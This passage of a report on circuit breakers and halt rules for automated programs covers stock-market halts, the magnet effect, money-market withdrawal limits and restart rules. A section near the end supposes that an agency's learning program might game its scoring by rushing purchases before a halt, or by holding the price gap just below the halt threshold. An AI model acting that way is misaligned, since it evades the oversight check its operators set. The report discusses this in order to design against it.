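x(t+1) = 0.5 · x(t) + the smaller of 0.7 · x(t) and 3

The gap rises from 4% to 4.8%, 5.4%, 5.7% and so on, but never passes 6%. Like the gradual limit, the cap stops the spiral but leaves the price stuck. Unlike that limit, it needs no index or threshold, so it cannot act too late. But because the cap also keeps the gap below 8%, the full halt is never triggered, and the price can stay too high for as long as the program runs.

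A cap is also a smaller mistake than a halt if the program dampens shocks. In case A, deviations grow by 10% a period on their own and the program removes 30% of them, so a halt at 5 let a shock of 6 keep growing. If the agency instead caps the program at 1.5 points a period, a shock of 6 shrinks to 5.1 and then 4.1. Under the cap, a deviation keeps growing only if it is above 15. This is a strong reason for an agency to start with a cap if it is unsure whether its program dampens shocks.

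*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested spending caps on language-model agents in the Beer Game, a classic management exercise. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory decide how much to order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and a shipment usually takes two weeks to arrive. A player who runs short tends to order too much. The supplier mistakes this for a jump in demand and orders too much in turn, so swings in orders grow at each step up the chain.

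The cap gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed. Total costs fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 39% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. Long and colleagues report two savings for a fourth model, Qwen-3 4B, of 3% and 22%. The larger saving comes from a cap of twice total customer demand, which also cut the cost of the worst of 30 runs by 45%. The worst run probably improved most because a cap has no effect on an agent that orders sensibly.

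However, the researchers set this cap using the total demand for the whole game, which a real buyer does not know in advance. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose cap offers little protection and that a tight one can keep an agent from responding to a genuine shortage. A budget for the whole period can also run out early, which a daily limit avoids. If the wheat agency spent its season's money in the first month, the cap would halt its spending completely for the rest of the season, whatever the state of the harvest.

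Retraining the model worked better than capping it. When Long and colleagues retrained Qwen-3 4B on the costs of the whole supply chain, its average cost fell by 40%, from 1,585 to 952, and adding the cap then brought only a small further gain. But retraining this way requires cost figures from every company in the chain. When they trained each agent only on its own costs, the chain did worse than with the original model.

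### Restrictions that add to the pressure

A restriction makes a price move worse if it creates orders in the same direction as the move, or lets such orders build up for later. A stop-loss, for example, is an instruction to sell a holding automatically once its price falls to a set level. It is a sensible way for a single investor to limit losses, but it adds sell orders when the price is already falling.

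Wang and Saxena compared the stop-loss with their loss limit at the same 3% threshold. The loss limit, which only stopped agents from trading, prevented most of the damage. The stop-loss, which sold the agents' shares, made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered more. In calm conditions, each share sold lowers the simulated price by $0.0004, so 400 agents selling all 120,000 shares in the same second would lower a $100 price by $48.

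Whether a stop-loss cascade dies out depends on how much extra fall each point of fall sets off. Call this k. If k is below 1 and stays the same throughout:

total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

An initial fall of 3% becomes 6% if k is 0.5 and 15% if k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until the holders have nothing left to sell. Because k rises with the number of investors who have stop-losses at similar levels, a rule that is safe for one agent can be disastrous when hundreds adopt it.

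Adding the freeze did not help, because the stop-loss orders ran on the broker's prices and bypassed it. The outside crash ended in collapse in all 150 runs. An agency's restriction therefore has to cover every way its programs can place an order, including through their own safety features.

Reversing an action is less dangerous when the reversal pushes the index back towards normal. If the wheat agency's purchases have driven the price up, selling the wheat back will bring it down. But it can easily bring it down too far. Suppose the agency halts buying at a gap of 8.3% and then sells back one day's purchases each day, the most recent first, and that a sale lowers the price as much as the purchase raised it. The gap then develops as follows:

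| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt only | 4.1% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Halt and sell back | −0.7% | −4.4% | −5.5% | −5.6% |

One day of selling almost closes the gap between the price and the reference price. After four days, the price is further below the reference price than it was above it when the bad harvest report first raised it, and the agency has lost the reserve it was building. If an agency reverses purchases, it should stop selling as soon as the gap has closed.

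Price bands can cause unfilled orders to build up. Hong Kong uses a band instead of a pause. As Lee explains, when an order for a major stock would trade too far from the price five minutes earlier, trading is limited to a set band for five minutes. Using that earlier price as the reference is better than using a five-minute average, because a 9% fall over four minutes registers as the full 9%. Buyers and sellers can also keep adjusting their orders. But if there are more sellers than buyers at the bottom of the band, the unfilled sell orders collect there.

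*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulates 1,000 traders exchanging a share worth 10,000 points when a burst of mistaken sell orders hits the market and stop-loss orders add to the fall. The price limit sets a lowest permitted price, based on the market price some time earlier, and raises any sell order below it to that price. A circuit breaker at the same level instead stops all orders for a while.

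The price limit and the circuit breaker often worked equally well. With a limit 100 points below the price 10,000 orders earlier, both held the fall to 315 points, compared with about 2,050 when the limits were too loose to matter. But with a limit 20 points below the price 2,000 orders earlier, the price fell by 302 points under the price limit and only 207 under the circuit breaker. Unfilled orders in the model expire after 10,000 steps. If the price limit moves down before then, unfilled sell orders remain at each of its earlier levels, and the price has to rise through all of them to recover. At one badly chosen setting, the price limit made the fall slightly deeper, at 2,194 points, than having no effective limit. Mizuta and Yagi caution that their results apply to single stocks and to falls that start with mistaken orders.

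They also tried cancelling the orders that were too low instead of moving them to the limit. With the 20-point limit, the difference from the circuit breaker almost disappeared. They consider this unrealistic on a real exchange, because investors would place new orders at the limit. But an agency can require its own program to cancel orders. When a restriction blocks an order, the agency should delete it and have the program calculate a new one from current prices after the restriction ends, so that a queue of old orders is not released all at once.

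## Allowing for people and programs that act before the threshold is reached

The trading agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation had no information that a freeze was possible. Real traders usually know the rules of their market, and a published threshold gives some of them a reason to act before the index reaches it.

The wheat-selling program would keep next month's price gap at 6%, but the gap would be 10% if the program stopped. A flour mill can buy next month's wheat today and store it at a cost of half a percentage point. Doing so saves the mill four points if the program stops, so buying early pays whenever the mill thinks the chance of a halt is more than one in eight. In what is known as the magnet effect, early purchases widen the gap and make a halt more likely, so mills that had been willing to wait start buying too.

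With the wheat-buying program, anticipation narrows the gap because farmers hurry to sell before the biggest buyer stops. Anticipation moves the index toward the threshold when the halt would take away something people need during the shock, such as the chance to sell in a falling stock market.

### Why prices fall faster near a halt

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed that a magnet effect can arise without panic, in a model where everyone knows the rule, sees the same news and plans ahead. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works through a simple example.

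A stock pays one dividend at the end of the day, and news about that dividend has a volatility of 3% a day. There are two groups of investors. The optimists own 90% of the wealth and forecast the dividend correctly, while the pessimists expect it to grow by two percentage points a day less. Because their forecasts differ, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, and the pessimists sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If the price falls 5% below its opening level, the market closes for the rest of the day.

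Without the halt, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. With three quarters of the day left, a share that the optimists value at $100 is worth about $98.50 to the pessimists. If the optimists have 90% of the wealth, the price is about $99.85.

Investors who have borrowed to buy shares normally sell some when the price falls, so that they can still repay the loan. They cannot do this once the market closes, and a bad enough dividend would ruin them. As a result, nobody in the model is willing to borrow or sell short at the moment of closure. The optimists cannot afford all the shares with their own money, so the pessimists have to hold the rest, which they will do only at their own valuation. The price therefore drops to $98.50, however little the pessimists own.

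The optimists anticipate this. Without a halt rule, they would buy more as the price fell, which would dampen the fall. With the rule, they instead sell shares to pay off their loans as the threshold gets close, which amplifies the fall.

Bad news then lowers the price both because the dividend will be smaller and because the pessimists' view counts for more. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold reaches 6%, compared with at most about 3.2% without the rule. News that cuts the expected dividend by 1% cuts the price by about 2%. The effect is weaker late in the day, when a closure would be short, and stronger when there are few pessimists, because the price then has further to fall to reach their valuation.

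The rule also makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. This complicates the advice to count how often the index crossed each candidate threshold in the past, because counts from before the rule will be too low. An agency that relies on them may set the threshold too tight.

In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues find that a halt can still leave investors better off overall if enough of the trading is based on mistaken beliefs. A halt prevents people from passing risk to others who can bear it more easily, but it also protects those who bet on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average. Few recipients of a benefit payment are speculating, so halting such a program offers little of this protection.

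Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how Chen and colleagues tested the model on transactions between 2013 and 2020 in E-mini S&P 500 futures, which closely track the US share index. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold, which let them use years of trading instead of a handful of halts. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume climbed above normal. These results match the model. But a market that has just fallen 5% is usually volatile whether or not a halt lies ahead, so part of the pattern may be due to the fall itself rather than the nearby threshold.

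### China's four-day circuit breaker

The CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies fell 45% between June and August 2015. The securities regulator proposed a market-wide circuit breaker that September and brought it into force on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% up or down from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day, the market's fall reached 5% at 1:12 p.m. and triggered a halt. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the market closed at 1:33 when the fall reached 7%. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. The market reopened at 9:57 and closed for the day at 9:58, so investors had less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator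 suspended the rule from the next day. The market lost more than 10% over the four trading days the rule was in force.

The narrow gap between the tiers explains some of this, even without a magnet effect. If prices moved at random with a volatility of 3% a day, the market would have had a 48% chance of falling another two points between reopening at 9:57 on 7 January and the close. With a six-point gap, as in the United States, the chance would have been about 3%.

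The speed of the fall is harder to explain, because at the same volatility the chance of a two-point fall during the halt and the first minute of trading is only about 1%. But if volatility was 6% a day, the chance was about 20%, so even the speed is not conclusive.

Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in minute-by-minute prices of index futures, excluding data after each day's first halt. As the CSI 300 neared the threshold, its futures were no more likely to fall than before. Even very close to the threshold, they fell in only about half the minutes. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly either.

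Sudden price jumps occurred in 1.6% of minutes under the rule, up from 0.48% in the ten trading days before it. The chance of a jump in a given minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point the index moved towards the 5% threshold. In a separate control period without the rule, when the index moved far enough to have caused a halt, distance from the threshold made no significant difference. Traders also exchanged 81 contracts a minute under the rule, up from 52 in the ten days before it, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed. This is what one would expect if more people were rushing to trade but no more were offering to trade with them.

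The sample is small, with only ten jumps in the main contract while the rule was in force. The link with distance also appeared in one of two other index futures but was not significant in the other. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news in those four days, which is debatable because China's central bank lowered the yuan's reference rate by about 0.5% shortly before the market opened on 7 January.

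China also limited single stocks, which normally could not rise or fall more than 10% in a day. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found that the two rules strengthened each other. Among stocks that hit their upper limits while the rest of the market was collapsing, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of its own threshold, apparently because buyers hurried to finish before the whole market shut. The sixfold figure comes from a small group of stocks and only one of their measures of distance, but an agency adding a threshold should still check which others already apply.

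Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price discovery and added to volatility.

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes a similar experience in New York on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. after the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%. The market reopened half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. Observers at the time thought that having the two thresholds so close together, and the threat of an early close, might have added to the selling. The first threshold was also too low, since the Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on eleven earlier days since 1945.

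### Withdrawal limits on money market funds

Money market funds hold short-term debt, and many companies and households use them like bank accounts. In 2014 the SEC adopted a threshold rule for funds that lend to businesses or local governments. The threshold was based on a fund's weekly liquid assets, meaning cash and securities it could turn into cash within about a week. If these fell below 30% of the fund's total assets, its board could charge investors a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals, or block withdrawals for up to ten business days. Funds published the percentage every day.

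The rule was meant to stop runs, but withdrawals push a fund towards the threshold because it normally pays them out of its liquid assets. A fund that starts with 40% of its assets in liquid form reaches the 30% threshold after investors withdraw 14% of its money. A fund that starts at 35% reaches it after they withdraw 7%.

Leaving early is also cheap. If the fund pays 0.3 percentage points a year more than a fund that holds only government debt, moving to the government fund for a month costs 0.025% of the investment. An investor should therefore move if the chance of a 2% fee that month is above 1.25%.

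Over two weeks in March 2020, large investors withdrew about 30% of the money in institutional prime funds, which lend to companies and banks. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that investors withdrew money faster from funds whose liquid assets were closer to 30% of total assets, the threshold below which a fund could charge a fee or block withdrawals. The possibility of these restrictions was enough to speed up withdrawals, even though no fund had imposed them.

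The rule is a plausible cause of the withdrawals, because a fund with 32% in liquid assets can still pay many investors and nothing else about its finances changes abruptly at 30%. However, investors might also run from a fund that is short of cash without such a rule. The rule also gave managers a reason to hoard liquid assets instead of using them. Some sold longer-term debt to pay investors when few people wanted to buy it. The outflows eased after the Federal Reserve announced emergency lending on 18 March so that banks could buy assets from the funds.

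In 2023 the SEC removed the link between liquid assets and fees, and ended funds' power to block withdrawals temporarily. It also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in one day, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. Investors find it harder to act before this threshold is reached, because they place their orders before anyone knows the day's total.

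### Evidence that thresholds can calm people

The present US circuit breaker first tripped in March 2020, four times in ten days. The S&P 500 reached its 7% threshold at these times and then moved as follows:

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
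| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group, which the exchanges and the brokerage regulator FINRA set up to study these halts, found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell 6.1% and then reversed. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold but did not reach it. The group inferred that prices had settled at levels that had little to do with the thresholds. It drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, because the index never came near it.

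These four halts provide limited evidence. The lows after a halt show little about whether people rushed to sell before it. On three of the days, bad news had arrived overnight and futures had already hit their own 5% limit, so shares reached the threshold within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March they reached it in one second, which was too little time for people to rush to sell.

18 March was the only day when prices approached the threshold gradually, falling for about two hours before the halt. In the last few minutes before it, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to its January level for most kinds of stock. That does not look like a panic, but the evidence comes from a single day, and the exchanges were evaluating their own rule.

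The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, studied trades and quotes around the same halts. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased right after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Chen told Vereckey that there had been no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

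Several studies of single stocks also provide evidence against a magnet effect. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the magnet effect of price limits*, examined the Spanish exchange, where a stock that reaches its limit enters an auction lasting about five minutes. They found no sign that traders brought their orders forward. Brogaard and Roshak (2016), in *Prices and Price Limits*, studied the US price bands and found that extreme price moves became rarer and less severe.

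The largest of these studies, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2018), analysed trades in all ordinary Shanghai and Shenzhen shares from 2000 to 2011. Prices moved more slowly as they neared their daily limits, and they slowed more before lower limits than before upper ones. In bear markets during those years, the average trade moved the price down by 0.072% fourteen trades before a stock hit its lower limit, but by only 0.050% at the last trade.

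Wan and colleagues studied only days on which a stock hit its limit, so their results describe how prices moved toward the limit but cannot show whether the limit made such days more common.

Traders who don't fear a limit can also exploit it. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, used account records from Shenzhen to show that large investors tended to buy a stock on the day it hit its upper limit and sell it the next day. The more they bought, the more the price later fell back.

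### What could reconcile the results

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, describe the evidence as mixed and hard to generalise. Market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers study single stocks, and rules vary widely between exchanges. Many early studies also used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the minutes before a limit was reached.

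The length of the restriction probably explains much of the disagreement. At a volatility of 3% a day, a share price typically moves about 0.3% in five minutes, 0.6% in fifteen minutes and 2.9% in six hours. A trader facing Spain's short auction has little to lose by waiting. A Chinese investor on the morning of 7 January risked being unable to sell for a whole day, and a money market investor risked two weeks without cash. A price limit on a single stock is milder still, because people can keep trading at or within the limit.

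People also need time and a cheap way to act before the threshold is reached. Investors in money market funds had days to withdraw and could do so at almost no cost, while shareholders on 16 March had neither the time nor a cheap way to sell.

The effects of a circuit breaker also depend on how well informed traders are. Magnani and Munro's *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* describes a laboratory market in which investors feared a future shortage of buyers and received news about it over time. Circuit breakers could have perverse effects on trading when that information was poor, but could leave people better off when it was good. China's rule was three days old when it tripped for the last time, and most people trading under it were individuals. The US rule had been in place for seven years by March 2020, and its users were still learning from each halt. Shares reopened faster after the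 halt on 18 March than after the earlier ones.

Finally, the studies do not all measure the same thing. Jian and colleagues found a magnet effect in China only in price jumps, and would have reported none if they had looked only at the direction of prices and ordinary volatility.

The money market case is the closest warning for a public agency. The people affected could see the index, their own actions moved it, the restriction was long, and they lost almost nothing by acting early. An agency whose program has all four features should expect people to act early.

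### Ways to weaken the magnet effect, and their costs

Moving the tiers further apart is the simplest change. It gives people time to trade after the first halt before they have to worry about the second, but nothing interrupts a fall between the two thresholds. Vereckey also reports Chen's advice to set the first threshold in proportion to the market's normal volatility. That would have meant a wider limit in China than in the United States, but China's was narrower.

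A shorter or milder restriction gives people less reason to rush to act before it begins. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 1992 proposal by Ananth Madhavan to replace trading halts with periodic auctions, which would let people keep trading, but less often. But a shorter restriction gives officials less time to find out what went wrong.

Making the restriction gradual has a similar effect. If the wheat-selling program cuts its sales in four equal steps, each step raises the price by about one point instead of four. Buying before a single step saves the mill one point and costs half a point in storage, so it is worthwhile only if the mill thinks the step is more likely than not to happen. A mill that expects all four steps in quick succession would still buy early. The agency also loses some of the program's dampening effect sooner than it would with a single halt.

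An agency could keep the threshold secret or choose it at random. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 6% and 10%. When the gap reaches 6%, the chance of a halt within the next percentage point is one in four, which is already enough to make the mill buy. If there has been no halt by 7%, the chance rises to one in three, then to one in two at 8% and to certainty at 9%. The random threshold spreads the early buying over a wider range and makes it start sooner.

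The agency can keep the chance of a halt from climbing by setting it at one in four for each further point above 6%. But then the program is still running at 10% about a third of the time. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the agency followed its rule, and anyone who learns the threshold can profit from it.

Discretion also creates uncertainty, because nobody can be sure that an official will order the halt, but it may do little to prevent early action. Under the money market rule, fund boards had full discretion below the 30% threshold, and investors still rushed to withdraw their money.

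A discretionary halt may also frighten people who assume officials know something they do not. Even automatic halts seem to have a somewhat similar effect. Winkelmann (2025) reports that when halts in E-mini futures followed economic news, traders treated the halts as additional information, and prices systematically overshot the level the news justified.

Some proposals would trigger the rule on signs of a run or a breakdown instead of on a price. Madhavan suggested tying the trigger to trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices, and Chen recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models a circuit breaker that uses the chances of a shortage of buyers now and later to be strictest when a run would do the most harm. In this model, a well-calibrated rule prevents runs. But somebody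 has to estimate those chances during a crisis, and traders who can make the same estimate will still see the halt coming.

### Whether learning agents would anticipate more sharply

People have little practice with halts. The US circuit breaker tripped only once between 1988 and early 2020, so most traders in March 2020 had never worked through one. A program that learns by trial and error can go through thousands of simulated halts before it makes a real trade. If acting early is profitable, the program will probably learn to do it and how early to start. The investors in Chen and colleagues' model calculate the effects of the rule exactly, so they may resemble such programs more than they resemble people. If so, the model's prediction that volatility almost doubles near the threshold would be more relevant to a market full of learning programs than to the markets studied so far.

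AI agents can also respond to an approaching threshold faster than people can. On three of the four days in March 2020, the index fell 7% before most people could have responded, though a program could have. If many agents learned from similar data, they might all start selling at nearly the same price.

However, a program trained on records without any halts might ignore the threshold completely, because it has never experienced being unable to trade. Even a language model that has read about the rule might not act on it. This would be easy to test in a simulation like Wang and Saxena's by telling half of the agents about the freeze and comparing how the two groups trade just above the threshold.

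An agency's own program may be the first to anticipate the rule. Suppose the wheat-buying program is scored on filling the reserve before the season ends. A halt would stop it from buying, so a program that learns may buy more heavily when the gap reaches 7%, and those purchases may push the gap to 8%. If the agency instead deducts points for each halt, the program may learn to hold the gap at 7.9% indefinitely.

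Hiding the threshold from the program would not prevent this, because the program can infer it from the prices at which past halts began. It helps more to remove the reward for rushing, which the agency can do by scoring the program only on days when it is free to buy and lowering its target by the tonnage that the purchasing officers buy during a halt. A daily limit on tonnage also restricts how much the program can bring forward if the scoring is flawed.

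## Deciding when automated action resumes

The simplest way to end a halt is to restart the program as soon as the index falls back below the threshold. If the program amplifies deviations, this rule makes it stop and start endlessly. In case B, deviations grow by 10% a period while the program runs and shrink by 20% a period during a halt, which begins when the deviation exceeds 5. A deviation that starts at 4 goes to 4.4, 4.84, 5.32, 4.26, 4.69, 5.15 and 4.12, and never settles.

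The rule halts the program every three or four periods. This is rapid switching, in which a restriction repeatedly starts and stops while the index stays near the threshold. Ordinary news can also cause it by pushing the index back and forth across the threshold. At the wheat agency, rapid switching would force officers to take over the buying and hand it back every few days, and suppliers could not plan their deliveries.

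### Restarting at a lower level

The usual remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the level at which a restriction starts and the level at which it ends. The wheat agency, for example, stops buying above 8% and resumes only after three days below 4%. If the program in case B can restart only when the deviation is below 1, the deviation falls from 5.32 to 0.89 over eight periods, then takes another 19 periods to climb back above 5.

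Halts occur one-eighth as often, but the program is still halted about 30% of the time. That share depends only on how fast deviations grow and shrink, because 20% shrinkage in three periods out of ten cancels 10% growth in the other seven. The average deviation does fall, from 4.7 to about 2.5, but each halt lasts eight periods instead of one, which gives people more reason to act before it begins. The program also amplifies shocks as much as before.

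### When the index arrives late

Now suppose the original rule, with no hysteresis, uses figures that are two periods old. The deviation passes 5 as before, but the program runs for two more periods and pushes it to 6.4. Once the halt begins, the old figures stay above 5 for four periods, so the deviation drops to 2.6 before the program restarts. With a delay of d periods, the swings stay between these limits:

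lowest = 5 · 0.8^(d+1)

highest = 5 · 1.1^(d+1)

The three versions of the rule compare as follows:

| Rule | Limits of the swings | Periods from one halt to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Restart below 5 | 4.0 and 5.5 | 3 or 4 |
| Restart below 1 | 0.8 and 5.5 | 26 or 27 |
| Restart below 5, figures two periods old | 2.6 and 6.7 | 10 to 14 |

Hysteresis would not lower the higher peak, because the program overshoots before the halt begins. The agency would have to lower the threshold from 5 to about 4.1 to keep the deviation under 5.5 with figures this old.

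### Limiting how often the program can switch

Engineers also prevent rapid switching by making a system stay in each state for a minimum time, called the dwell time. This also guards against instability, which switching between two procedures can cause even if each procedure would be stable on its own.

Suppose the wheat agency tracks the price gap and its reserve shortfall, and each would halve every day if nothing else affected it. While the program runs, it bids harder when the reserve is short, so each point of shortfall adds 2 points to the next day's price gap. During a halt, the officers put off buying when wheat is expensive, so each point of price gap adds 2 points to the next day's shortfall.

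Both start at 1 point. If the program keeps running, the price gap rises to 2.5 points, then falls to 2.3, 1.6 and 1.1 before dying out. If the program and the officers take turns every day, the price gap reaches 11 points on the third day and keeps growing. Both problems disappear if each side stays in charge for at least five days at a time.

In a 1999 paper, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the minimum has to hold only on average. Their condition is that in any stretch of time T,

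number of switches ≤ N + T/D

where D is the average dwell time and N allows for short bursts. With N at 2 and D at 10 days, the agency could switch at most five times in any 30 days, but two of those switches could come on successive days.

The proof uses a measure of how far the system is from normal. Between switches the measure shrinks at some rate r, and each switch multiplies it by at most some factor m. The system therefore returns to normal if

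D > ln(m) / r

If a switch can double the measure, and the measure then shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a day, the minimum time between switches, D, must be more than 6.9 days. Hespanha and Morse also showed that hysteresis can keep switching slow enough on average without a fixed minimum.

Two later results make the condition stricter. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* adds an upper limit on delays. Della Rossa and Tanwani's *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2025) shows by counterexample that a dwell time long enough as a fixed minimum may be too short if only the average has to meet it.

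A fixed minimum time can also be dangerous, because it keeps the program running after a bad restart. If the program in case B had to run for ten periods from a deviation of 4, the deviation would reach 10.4. Hespanha and Morse warn that in nonlinear systems, where growth can accelerate, the deviation might grow without bound before the minimum time is up. An amplifying program should therefore have a minimum halt time but no minimum running time.

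Their theorem assumes that every state is stable on its own, so it does not cover case B. *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems* (Zhai et al., 2001) extended the approach to systems that include unstable states. In case B, the deviation dies out only if the program runs less than about 70% of the time. Running the program for two periods and turning it off for one multiplies the deviation by 0.97, while running it for three and turning it off for one multiplies the deviation by 1.06.

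A fixed timetable of two periods on and one off would remove the deviation, which the threshold rule never does. But the agency would have to halt the program a third of the time, even when nothing was wrong.

The 15-second wait in the US single-stock rule also prevents many switches between trading and pausing. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Eighteenth Amendment* (2018), 63% of the episodes in which a stock reached the edge of its price band ended within one second, and only 4% led to a pause.

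### Returning gradually or after a repair

An agency can also bring the program back in stages. In case B, the program multiplies deviations by 0.9 at a third of its full size, by 1.0 at two thirds and by 1.1 at full size. An agency that increased the size in thirds would see deviations shrink, then hold steady, then grow, and could go back to a safe size.

These differences take a long time to detect, as they do in a small pilot. With the same daily news as in the test that paused the program on random days, a hundred days at one size give a standard error of 0.05, barely enough to distinguish 1.0 from 1.1. The agency would learn almost nothing from a week without problems at each stage, so a gradual return that fast would do little more than spread out the restart.

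Only a repair removes the cause. The wheat-buying program's purchases add 70% of today's gap to tomorrow's, and a repair would have to cut that to below 50%. A review before the restart should first establish whether the program caused the rise, for example by checking its share of all wheat purchases.

Reviews take time, so requiring one after every false halt would be wasteful. Borsa Italiana, the Italian exchange, has used a procedure that becomes stricter when halts repeat. When a stock hit its limit, the exchange froze trading for five minutes and deleted the order responsible. If the stock hit a limit again afterward, an auction replaced ordinary trading. The wheat agency could similarly restart its program automatically after one halt but require a review after a second in the same month.

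### Restarting a program that dampens shocks

All these precautions depend on the index improving during a halt. In case A it gets worse by 10% a period, so the program can never meet a condition for resuming such as "below 4". Waiting for a review also does harm, since a deviation of 5.5 grows to 10.7 in seven periods.

A dampening program should instead restart after a fixed time, even if the index is still high. If the halt lasts three periods, a shock of 6 grows to 8.0, and the program then brings it down to 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. This works only if the agency suspends the threshold until the index is back below 5, because otherwise the rule would immediately halt the program again. If the agency has misjudged the program and it amplifies shocks, the restarted program will keep making the shock larger, with no threshold to stop it. Capping the program's size while the threshold is suspended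 would limit the damage.

### When switching is expensive

Hysteresis can be worthwhile even without rapid switching, if each change is costly. *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (Cha, Han and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) models a firm that chooses how much of its work to automate. Automation reduces losses, which arrive in clusters, but it costs money to run. Changing the level of automation also has a cost, proportional to the size of the change.

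The best policy is to leave the level alone unless changing it saves more than the change costs. If a is the level of automation, H(a) is the total of present and expected future costs apart from the cost of changing, and k is the cost per unit of change, the firm does nothing as long as

|H′(a)| ≤ k

Suppose the cost of having the wrong level of automation, a, is 50(a − a*)², where a* is the ideal level, and k is 25. In calm times a* is 40%, and the firm operates at that level. A crisis raises a* to 80%, but the firm stops at 55% because a further increase would cost more than it saves. When calm returns, cutting back would also cost more than it saves, so the firm stays at 55%. Cha and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which automation added during a crisis remains after the crisis ends.

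The formula suggests that an agency should base the gap between the halting and restarting levels on the cost of switching. If switching costs nothing, the model gives no reason for a gap. It also implies that a restriction may stay in force long after the danger has passed because lifting it is too expensive.

Cha and colleagues assume that automation reduces losses, so their model provides little information about amplifying programs. They are also inconsistent about one feedback. More automation makes severe conditions more likely under their formal assumption, but calm conditions more likely in their simulations. The inaction formula holds either way, provided H has the bowl shape they assume.

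### Reopening a market after a pause

Stock exchanges have far more experience with restarts than any public agency. They usually reopen with a single-price auction, as Korea's does, to clear the orders that build up during a pause.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, used Nasdaq order records to study the single-stock pauses that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash of May 2010. They compared trading after pauses with trading after similar price moves before the rules existed. The pauses improved price discovery while they lasted. But once trading resumed, prices were more volatile and it was harder to trade without moving them, so they conclude that pauses do not calm markets.

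An earlier version of the paper, *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017), also found that pauses tended to break short-term price trends. So a pause can interrupt a spiral and still be followed by volatility when activity resumes. An agency that restarts its program might see its index jump and halt the program again, even though the restart caused the jumps. It could allow for this by ignoring the first readings after a restart, but only if the escape time is long enough.

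The comparison relies on finding earlier price moves that were similar. Research on Japanese shares has produced more favourable results. Pauses in Japan attracted traders willing to take the other side, especially in thinly traded stocks, and prices often reversed. The pauses helped less with volatile stocks that had recently been falling, where help is most needed.

The SEC views the current US rule, which combines pauses with price bands, more favorably. Under the earlier, simpler pauses, there were on average about 36 cases a month in which exchanges had to cancel at least six trades in one stock in a day, compared with about 13 under the current rule. This does not contradict Hautsch and Horvath, because bands can prevent absurd prices even if trading remains volatile when it restarts.

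### Repeated pauses on 24 August 2015

The restart procedure failed badly on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after turmoil in Asian markets. A study by the SEC's staff, published that December (National Law Review, *Research Note*, 2016), reported that SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40 (summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha, *Equity Market Volatility*).

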